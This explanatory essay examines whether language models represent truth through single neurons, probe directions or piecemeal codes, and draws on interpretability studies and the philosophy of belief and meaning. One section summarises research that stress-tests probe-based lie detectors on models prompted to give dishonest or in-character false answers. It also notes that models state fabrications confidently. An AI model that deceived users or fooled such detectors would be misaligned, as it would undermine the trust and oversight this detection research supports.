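# Can a neural network represent truth without a truth neuron?

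## What a truth neuron would be

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Systems such as ChatGPT answer questions by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Some of the answers are true and some are invented, and the two often read alike. A truth neuron would be a single number inside the network that differs between true and invented answers, and that the network's answers depend on.

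*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", which it classes as valid, with "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29", which it classes as an error. The statements have the same form, and nothing in the grammar, tone or length marks the error. Real models produce such errors too. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

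Researchers call such output a hallucination, or fabrication, meaning fluent text that is false or that has no support in the model's training data or prompt. An output may meet just one of these conditions. For example, a model may repeat an error from its training data, which is false but supported, or make a lucky guess that is true but unsupported.

A network computes a different set of internal numbers for each of the two birthday sentences. Much of the difference comes from the names and dates. The question is whether some of it comes from one sentence being true and the other false, and whether that part also appears between true and false sentences about capitals, chemistry and sums.

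### From text to the next word

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains next-token prediction with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and turns each into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers that change it. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

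A hidden state is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Current language models are transformers, whose layers add to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The two parts of each layer are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward layer, which then processes each token's hidden state separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

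The feedforward layer is where most of the talk of neurons belongs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its computation in two steps. For a hidden state x, each unit u takes the value

n_u = g(x · w_u),

where w_u is a list of learned weights and g is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each unit then adds a fixed vector v_u to the residual stream, scaled by its value, so that the output of the whole layer is the sum of all the n_u v_u. A unit therefore has a pattern that raises its value and a fixed contribution that grows with it. Ferrando and colleagues keep the word "neuron" for the n_u and call other coordinates "units". In what follows both words mean one number computed inside the network, usually one of the n_u.

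One reason to look for a truth neuron among these numbers is that the function g acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the individual coordinates from other directions in the space. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with one of its coordinates, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out. The design of the feedforward layer guarantees that units exist, but not that any of them represents something a person would recognise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing neurons as coordinates of the architecture and features as "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

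### Probes, ablation and steering

Suppose that a hidden state had only two units, A and B, and that four statements produced the following invented values.

| Statement | True? | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | no | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Penguins have feathers | yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Penguins have gills | no | 1 | 2 | −1 |

No cut-off on A sorts the true statements from the false, because the falsehood about Paris has a higher value than the truth about penguins. B fails for a similar reason. The difference A − B sorts all four. A linear probe is a small classifier that finds weighted combinations of this kind. Researchers fit it to hidden states of statements whose truth they know, then test it on others. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the common form, logistic regression,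 which for two units (and with a constant c) is

P(true) = σ(w_A A + w_B B + c), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With weights 2 and −2 and c = 0, the probe gives each true statement a probability of 0.88 and each false one 0.12. These weights are part of the probe, not the language model, so a probe can succeed by using information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. For this reason, Ferrando and colleagues treat high probe accuracy only as evidence of correlation.

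AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks cases, without depending on a choice of cut-off. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it for medical tests as the chance that a randomly drawn patient scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy person. For truth, it is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, the probe has an AUROC of 1. Unit A has 0.75, since it ranks the true statement higher in three of the four pairs. Unit B has 0.25, which becomes 0.75 when its sign is reversed, so it is as informative as unit A.

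Ablation means switching something off to see what the model loses. The simplest method, used in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), is to set the chosen units to zero. Experimenters can also ablate a direction by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along it. In the example, removing the A − B direction moves both Paris statements to (3.5, 3.5) and both penguin statements to (1.5, 1.5). This preserves the topic but removes the truth value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) observes that zero has no special meaning for a unit, and *reward-lens* (2026) warns that zeroing can put a model into states outside its normal range. A fall in accuracy may then reflect general damage. To guard against this, experimenters replace a unit's value with its average or its value on a different prompt, and ablate an equal number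 of random units for comparison.

In steering, the experimenter replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α a strength, or scales or fixes the values of particular units, and then observes the output. In the example, adding (−1, 1) to the state for "Paris is in France" gives (3, 4), the state for "Paris is in Spain". If a model then judged the true statement false, that would be evidence that its judgment depends on this direction.

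### Five conditions

A unit is a truth neuron, in the strict sense, if it meets five conditions:

1. Selectivity: its value separates true statements from false ones.
2. Generality: it does so across topics, with and without negation, and in different tasks.
3. Necessity: without it, the model loses the distinction.
4. Sufficiency: setting its value changes the model's verdict.
5. Uniqueness: no other units carry the same information.

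These criteria apply to all the evidence that follows. Others use the term more loosely. In *Truth Neurons*, for example, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) apply it to sets of between 35 and 655 units per model, which they zeroed together.

Most of these criteria have precedents in philosophy. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state counts as belief-like to the extent that it shows accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds to selectivity. Coherence (consistent results across negations, conjunctions and rephrasings) and uniformity (the same code in every domain) together make up generality. Necessity and sufficiency are two ways of testing use. Uniqueness, which makes the claim about a neuron rather than about representation in general, has no counterpart because their criteria apply to representations of any form.

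Selectivity cannot require perfect agreement with the facts, because a model may have learned falsehoods, and a unit that accurately reflected them would look mistaken. Harding's 2023 criteria for linguistic representations even require the possibility of error, so a state that could never misrepresent would not count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops that requirement. The disagreement matters little here, because any unit that can mark a statement as true can also mark a false one as true. Herrmann and Levinstein call the extra criterion redundant for that reason. Tests should therefore use settled facts that the model very probably learned.

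The generality requirement is hard to meet. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that scored above 80% on common facts and added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes had evidently found something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. It could be many things, such as whether a sentence is easy to verify online or whether most Westerners believe it. A truth neuron would also have to work across different tasks. A unit that only raised the score of the word "True" would do very well in a true-or-false quiz but have no bearing on whether the model writes an accurate biography.

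Necessity and sufficiency are separate conditions, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits. In the first, the output requires both A and B, so breaking either one breaks the output, but restoring A alone in a broken run does nothing. In the second, either A or B is enough, so restoring A repairs the output, but breaking A alone has no effect. The second case occurs in real transformers, where backup components take over when an experimenter disables the main one. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If ablating a unit has little effect, then, the unit may do nothing, or it may have a substitute.

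According to *Use and usability* (2026), a system can use an internal state in two senses. The state may influence outward behaviour, or it may influence other parts of the system without visibly changing behaviour. If ablating a neuron leaves every answer intact, the neuron isn't necessary for those answers, but it may still be necessary for processing elsewhere in the system.

A neuron can also be necessary without being unique, because other units may hold a copy of its information that has no influence on the output. A probe would find the copy, but ablating the original would still harm the network's performance.

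### A precedent: the sentiment unit

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported something close to such a neuron for the positive or negative tone of a text. A pre-transformer network was trained to predict the next character in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without any labels for tone. A cut-off on just one of its 4,096 units sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every unit. Fixing the unit at 1 made the network write praise, while fixing it at −1 made it write complaints with an occasional kind sentence. On selectivity and sufficiency, the unit does about as well as one could hope.

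The sentiment unit was evidently not unique, since plenty of information about tone lay elsewhere in the network. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) withheld the unit from the classifier in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences went from 91.76% to 91.87%. They then trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them outperformed the sentiment unit. The experiment does not show whether the network needs the unit, because they removed it only from the classifier's inputs and left the network's own computation unchanged.

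Generality is also in doubt. When Donnelly and Roegiest appended the word "Wonderful" to each test sentence, the accuracy of a classifier with access to all the units fell to 52.17%. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that later language models represent tone mostly along one direction in the space of hidden states. That direction need not coincide with any single unit.

So a striking result for one unit can be real and still not meet the strict definition. Radford and colleagues inferred from the narrow gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that the unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest discovered the sentiment information in the other units only by training classifiers without that unit.

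### Two questions in one

Whether a neural network can represent truth without a truth neuron involves two questions. The first is whether the network represents truth at all, meaning that something in its hidden states distinguishes true from false in general and that its output depends on that distinction. The first four conditions concern this question, and they apply to a direction or a group of units as well as to a single unit. The second is whether one unit carries the distinction alone, which is where the uniqueness condition applies.

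A network without a truth neuron may still represent truth. In the table above, neither A nor B is a truth neuron, but together they separate every true statement from every false one. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow for a model that tracks truth piecemeal rather than with one unit or one direction, using one internal code for the locations of cities, say, and another for the sizes of numbers. They argue that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth for a probe to find.

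## Truth, plausibility, confidence and recall told apart

A probe can sort true statements from false ones without tracking truth, as the probes that failed on negated sentences showed. True statements also tend to be more plausible, more often repeated and more familiar to the model. To find out whether a hidden state represents truth or one of these other properties, researchers need statements that have some of the four properties but not others.

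### Meaning and truth

Knowing what would make a sentence true is different from knowing whether it is true. The logician Alfred Tarski gave the usual way of stating what would make it true. In 1933 he published an analysis of truth which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* explains, began by asking what would count as a satisfactory definition. One of his requirements, which *Tarski’s theory of truth* calls material adequacy, is that the definition should imply, for every sentence of the language, an equivalence such as

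"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words in quotation marks name a sentence, and the words after "if and only if" give the condition under which that sentence is true. Anyone who understands English can accept the equivalence without having seen snow.

For many sentences, we know what would make them true but not whether they are true. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example "The Milky Way has an even number of stars". A language model could be in the same position with "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29". It could infer that Merivale was born in August, and translate the sentence into French, even if nothing in its hidden states marked the sentence as true or false.

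Some philosophers doubt that a language model grasps even the truth conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this challenge as symbol grounding: how could a model that receives only text, with no perception and no feedback from action, understand prompts about the external world? Grounding in this sense is a connection between words and things. An answer is also commonly called grounded if it rests on evidence stored in the model or supplied in the prompt. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses the word in this second sense when it argues that models trained to follow instructions produce fluent, confident text whether or not the answer is grounded.

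The two senses of "grounded" are independent. A robot that applies the word "wombat" to the animals in front of its camera could still invent a wombat's date of birth. A program that copies dates from a database has evidence for its answers but doesn't link the word to the animals. Neither kind of grounding guarantees truth, because the camera image may be misleading and the database may be wrong. From here on, "grounded" means supported by evidence.

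### Four signals that can pass for truth

Plausibility is how well the wording fits the patterns of ordinary text, including its grammar, topic and style. A plausible sentence can be false, as in fiction. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is a plausible description of the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, but no such city exists. Some facts also sound wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* tested several, including that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings and that a day on Venus is longer than its year. Reported confidence was moderate for these facts and highest for plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

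The Bikini Bottom example comes from Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They also compared the probabilities 21 models assigned to the key words of different kinds of statement. True statements ranked highest on average, but false statements about real places, drugs and words came next, ahead of statements that are correct within a work of fiction. A score based on these probabilities would partly separate real things from invented ones rather than truths from falsehoods.

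A statement can agree with most of the training text and still be false, because many people may have written the same falsehood. TruthfulQA, a widely used test, has 817 questions, mostly about common misconceptions in areas such as health, law and finance. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that the false answers appear frequently in training data. A probe that tracked agreement with most of that data would therefore mark them as true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that truthfulness probes probably capture the overlap between what people widely accept and what is true.

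Claims that people once believed are a good test of this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes to score statements such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. In a Llama model trained to play historical characters, the false beliefs of the character's era scored 0.43, and the training accounted for only 0.05 of that. The rest may reflect how often people once wrote such claims as fact, though topic, wording and the role-play prompt could also contribute. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear.

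Confidence can mean the probability a model assigns to its answer or the certainty it expresses in words. The certainty it expresses need not match its accuracy. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that the direction for stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to that of a probe for accuracy.

A model can remain confident in an answer that has become false since its training. A Llama 2 model with a training cutoff of September 2022 answered "Wolf" when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, although Shapiro had since taken over. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected 3,511 questions about office-holders, coaches and owners, and tested whether existing methods could identify the facts that had changed. Methods based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56, close to guessing.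 A probe trained to detect outdated facts reached 0.80 to 0.93 across six models. Its direction was almost perpendicular to those for correctness and uncertainty. Hidden states can't contain news from after the cutoff, so the probe presumably uses clues about which facts were likely to change. Those clues evidently have little effect on the model's confidence.

Recall is retrieving an association that the model stored in training, such as the link from Paris to France. It can produce falsehoods, and it can be absent when a statement is true. For example, if DeepSeek-V3 had no stored date for Kalai's birthday, a probe for recall would not reliably score the right date higher than a wrong one.

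Unfamiliar statements in a prompt can also change how a model judges familiar ones. Dies and colleagues placed 100 statements about invented entities before a true statement and tested whether the model still judged it true. For statements about cities, the typical model rejected about half of the truths that it had accepted without the invented statements. When the preceding statements came from fiction, it rejected 27%. In 15 of the 21 models, the rejected truths included rare or obscure concepts. The researchers also retrained probes with the invented statements labelled as true, and the retrained probes rejected fewer than 2% of the truths about cities that had previously been accepted. That is a weaker test, however, because the training data still included many real truths labelled as true.

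A popular misconception may be plausible, common in the training text, confidently asserted and easily recalled all at once. Testing a probe on one can show that the probe isn't tracking truth, but not what it is tracking instead. To find that out, researchers have to reverse one property at a time.

### What existing probes follow

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes three tests of this kind. To reverse likelihood, the researchers showed a model earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded such answers, which made a wrong answer the more probable continuation. To separate truth from a character's belief, they told the model to play someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. To reverse compliance, they asked for an answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets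 with a wrong answer in square ones.

The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value near 0 means the probe almost always ranked wrong answers above right ones.

| Training material for the probe | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
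| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Chat-format statements, plus questions that demand a wrong answer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes trained on plain statements do very well on likelihood, which counts against the idea that they merely measure how probable the words are. Every probe in the table fails on compliance except the last, which von Klinski and colleagues designed themselves. They suggest that a dishonest answer and a breach of instructions may produce similar hidden states because developers train models to be honest.

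Their own probe's perfect scores are not surprising, because its training questions were designed to break the link between truth and compliance. Its score of 0.976 on a separate set of replies, in which models had played characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, is more impressive. Passing the three tests doesn't guarantee such a result. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored only 0.171 when true and in-character replies followed the same role-play prompt. There must be other properties that it doesn't distinguish from truth.

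### Statements read and answers given

Input truth is whether a statement the model reads is true, and output truth is whether the answer it is producing is correct. A model instructed to answer every question wrongly should say "yes" when asked whether Paris is in Spain and "no" when asked whether Paris is in France. The two questions differ in input truth, since only the second describes a fact, but both answers are incorrect.

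Researchers can easily confuse the truth of an input statement with the answer the instructions call for. If they fit a probe only to cases where the model answers as instructed, the statement's truth and the prescribed answer determine each other, so the probe may learn either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a truth probe can therefore fail even though a linear probe could still recover the truth value from the same hidden states.

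It is sometimes possible to predict whether a model's answer will be true before the model produces it. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) builds on work by Cencerrado and colleagues, who trained a probe on the hidden state just after the model had processed a question. The probe predicted better than chance whether the model would answer a trivia question correctly, but it had more difficulty with mathematical questions. At that point the model had not yet produced a statement that could be true or false. The probe may have detected how difficult the question was, or whether the model had an answer stored.

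The distinction also affects what studies of role-play can establish. Sturgeon and colleagues placed a character's false beliefs in the user's message, so their probes measured input truth. Their results changed little when they scored the statements in the model's own turn, but the model still hadn't generated those statements. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used replies that the models had generated in character. A unit that marks false statements in the input might not detect fabrications, which occur in the output.

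### Four standards for a belief

There is a reason for each of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), but each also faces an objection.

One argument for accuracy is that true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. Another comes from the philosophy of interpretation, where we make sense of someone who speaks an unknown language by first assuming they are right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. But tests of accuracy need settled facts, and on those, truth coincides with other properties, such as acceptance by scientists. These tests can't help with open questions such as whether string theory is correct, where it would be most interesting to know what a model believes.

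To be coherent, a state that represents degrees of belief should satisfy

P(A) + P(not A) = 1,

and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Otherwise there would be no clear answer to what the model believes. But coherence does not require truth, since the facts of an imaginary world can be perfectly coherent. Nor do people fully achieve it. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, recounts the case of the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the train tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

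A belief, unlike mere information, should influence what the model does. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of animal tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow knows nothing about it. But it is hard to say what influence to expect from a belief. If an experimenter changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should replace "are" with "is". Beliefs have no such fixed effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think that an umbrella will help. Similarly, a model could use the same state to answer honestly under one instruction and to lie under another.

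Hofweber and colleagues raise a more basic worry that would apply even to a state that met all four standards. A false belief is defective because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining, falsely, that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states are defective only when they lead to bad predictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such states are not beliefs, though they think further training that rewards truthfulness could make them beliefs. Their argument is about what counts as a belief, and it leaves open whether a hidden state reliably separates truths from falsehoods.

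### Whether uniformity is a fair demand

Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity so strictly that they would count a model as having two codes even if it used one direction for facts about cities and just the reverse of that direction for facts about numbers. The main reason for requiring uniformity is practical, since a uniform code would let researchers fit a probe to questions whose answers they know and then use it on questions whose answers they don't.

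That explains why people would like models to be uniform, but it doesn't show that beliefs must be. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and call the requirement pragmatic. Many accounts of belief don't mention internal codes. Dispositionalists, for example, think the pattern of behaviour is what matters. The *Belief* entry illustrates their view with an alien named Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on inside his head.

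Human beliefs may not be uniform either. Egan describes Lucille, who can't say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, but answers "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. She has the information but can recall it only when asked in certain ways. Egan argues that philosophers should allow for such fragmented beliefs rather than look for a single state behind all of a person's behaviour. A language model could similarly represent the truth of a statement it reads but fail to produce the same fact when asked an open question.

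A lack of uniformity therefore doesn't show that a network fails to represent truth. It does count against a claim to have found a truth neuron or *the* truth direction, because either is supposed by definition to work across subjects.

Any representation of truth should arguably also be somewhat uniform across topics. If researchers could fit a new probe to every topic, each probe might succeed by using a different substitute for truth, such as how often a city and a country appear together, or how familiar a drug's name is. A probe that also works on a new topic is less likely to be using a substitute, unless the substitute carries over too. A reasonable compromise would be to allow different codes for different kinds of statement, as long as there is a general rule for finding them. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this. They cite evidence that probes for logically complex sentences work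 better at later layers, and say that a method that predicted the right layer for each sentence could still count as highly uniform.

### Statements on which the model has no verdict

A probe that can only answer "true" or "false" has no place for a statement that the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore add a third category. Let K be what the model learned in training, and let ζ and ξ be two thresholds. A statement A is then

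- true for the model if P(A | K) ≥ ζ,
- false for the model if P(not A | K) ≥ ξ,
- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

With both thresholds at 0.9, for example, the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars would be classed as neither true nor false, because it and its negation each have a probability of about 0.5. These probabilities still add up to 1, so a model can be undecided without being incoherent. One could also place such statements in the middle of a single scale from false to true, but a middle score would not show whether the model is undecided or the probe has failed to find the relevant information.

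Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also question two habits of earlier work. The first is treating human labels as a record of what the model has learned. People can check on a map whether Bissau is in Congo, but Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data. The second is reading only the last token, often the full stop, when the information may be clearest at an earlier word.

Their probe consists of three linear classifiers, one each for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. Each classifier is trained on all the tokens and learns which are informative, but these must come from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A further step combines the three scores into probabilities. The method also uses conformal prediction, a form of calibration that returns a set of labels containing the right one with at least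 a chosen probability. A set with two labels signals uncertainty.

The researchers tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the third category, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, even with a calibration step that allowed them to abstain. Asking the models directly was also unreliable, because they tended to overuse one answer. The three-way probe was more accurate and transferred better to subjects it had not been trained on.

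Its directions also affected the models' output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed the hidden state along each direction just before the word that completes a statement, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than the probability of a random word. The standardised effect was 0.439 for the direction that marks true statements, compared with 0.155 for a simple probe based on the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements. An earlier two-way probe scored 0.411 but transferred poorly to other topics.

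Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites. Opposite directions for "true" and "false" would have a cosine similarity of −1, and the measured values were less negative. This inference is weaker than it looks, because each classifier also has to exclude the third group, statements without a verdict. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and the third group at (0, 2), and that each direction points from the average of the other two groups to its own. The directions for true and false are then (1.5, −1) and (−1.5, −1), with a cosine of about −0.38, even though true and false statements differ only along one axis. The result does support the conclusion that the third group lies off the line between true and false statements.

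What this third signal represents is less certain. Only the invented statements contain unfamiliar names, so the classifier may be detecting that the model has no associations with a name, rather than that the model hasn't judged the statement true or false. Researchers also can't be sure that a name is new to a model if they can't fully inspect its training data, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges about similar statements. A better test would include familiar subjects on which the model has no answer, such as the number of stars in the Milky Way. If the same signal appeared there, it could not just be a reaction to unfamiliar names.

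## Whether training on text alone can produce a representation of truth

A probe can find a representation of truth only if training has produced one. According to a well-known argument, training a model to predict text could never produce one, because truth depends on how things are in the world and the model is trained only on text.

### The argument from form

The best-known statement of the argument is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands, and "meaning" for the link between a form and something outside language. An expression can be linked to a speaker's communicative intent, as when someone says "Open the window!" because they want some air. It can also be linked to its conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people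 use it. They don't choose between theories of conventional meaning, but they assume it comes with an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. The training data of a language model contain only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. A learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.
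4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's argument about meaning extends to truth only if a system can't represent whether a sentence is true without having learned what the sentence means, a premise they don't discuss. A model that has learned only form would have the quoted sentence in Tarski's equivalence but not the condition that makes it true.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at statistics but has never seen the islands, and in time it learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It can manage small talk. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can only send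 the kind of reply B used to send, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help.

The octopus story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction held for GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question. But later models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction, because even an octopus that always gave good advice would have had contact only with signals in a cable.

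The argument applies only to systems that learn purely by predicting text. Bender and Koller exempt models trained on reading comprehension tests, for instance, because the data for those tests specify how pieces of text are related in meaning.

Bender and Koller also discuss a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub. They argue that it would not learn to run programs, because it never observes what a program does with an input. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn something about meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems too strong, because a model that predicts text has to predict the expected results in unit tests too, and a good way to do so is to work out what the program does.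 Text can therefore record the relation between code and what it does, even though text was supposed to leave that relation out.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, deny the first premise, that the training data contain only form. Suppose some ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

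The difference can't lie in what Luke knows about Peano, because everything he has heard about him comes from one mistaken sentence. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This view is called externalism, since what fixes the reference lies largely outside the speaker's head. It also explains how people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about beeches. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have said something false.

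The text in a model's training data has the same kind of history, because the people who wrote it used "Peano" to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't show that its own words fail to refer. They don't conclude that the words do refer, and they say the real question is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that the externalist account itself requires someone who learns a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. It isn't obvious that a language model intends anything. Mandelkern and Linzen had already considered a version of this objection. They reply that the intention can't be very demanding, since small children manage it, but they leave open whether a model could have it.

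Mandelkern and Linzen also note that Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world, while they themselves ask only whether the model's words stand in that relation. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) therefore argues that externalism leaves something underdescribed, even if it explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses.

Even if a model's words refer, the model may be unable to tell which sentences are true. Luke's sentence can be false because his word refers to Peano, but nothing in Luke's mind marks the sentence as false. The history of a name can't distinguish true sentences from false ones, because the name has the same history in both.

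### States selected for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are concerned with a model's internal states, hold that a state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. First, it must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected it because it carries that information. The second condition gives the state a function, in the way that a heart has the function of pumping blood. This makes error possible, because a state whose function is to track something can fail to track it.

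On the first condition, they reject the idea that text shows a learner only one side of the relation. Text also carries information about the world it describes. For example, writers tend to relate events in the order they happened, and patterns in how words occur together reflect patterns in the things they describe. A model learns all this second-hand, but most people also learn about enriched uranium second-hand, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

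Their main argument for the second condition is about the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to make the preferred answers more likely. If people prefer accurate answers, this training strengthens whatever internal states help produce them. The model's success then depends on the facts as well as on which words usually follow which. Bender and Koller could accept much of this, because such a model no longer learns from form alone.

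Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about training on text prediction alone. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of Othello moves. Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its hidden states that encoded whether a square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they used these directions to change a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has strict rules and a small board, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect ordinary text to produce such states only in limited domains. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them about which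 kind of grounding matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if an untrained network happened to start with exactly the weights of a trained one, its states would not be about anything, because training never selected them. Yet every probe, ablation and steering experiment would give the same results on both networks. Such experiments therefore can't establish that a state is about the world in their sense, though they can establish that it separates true statements from false ones and that the output depends on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models have a conception of truth.

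### Why keeping track of truth helps prediction

Neither reply explains why a network that predicts text should develop a general distinction between true and false statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require the network to grasp meaning. This challenges the premise that a system must learn what sentences mean before it can represent whether they are true.

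The truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next.

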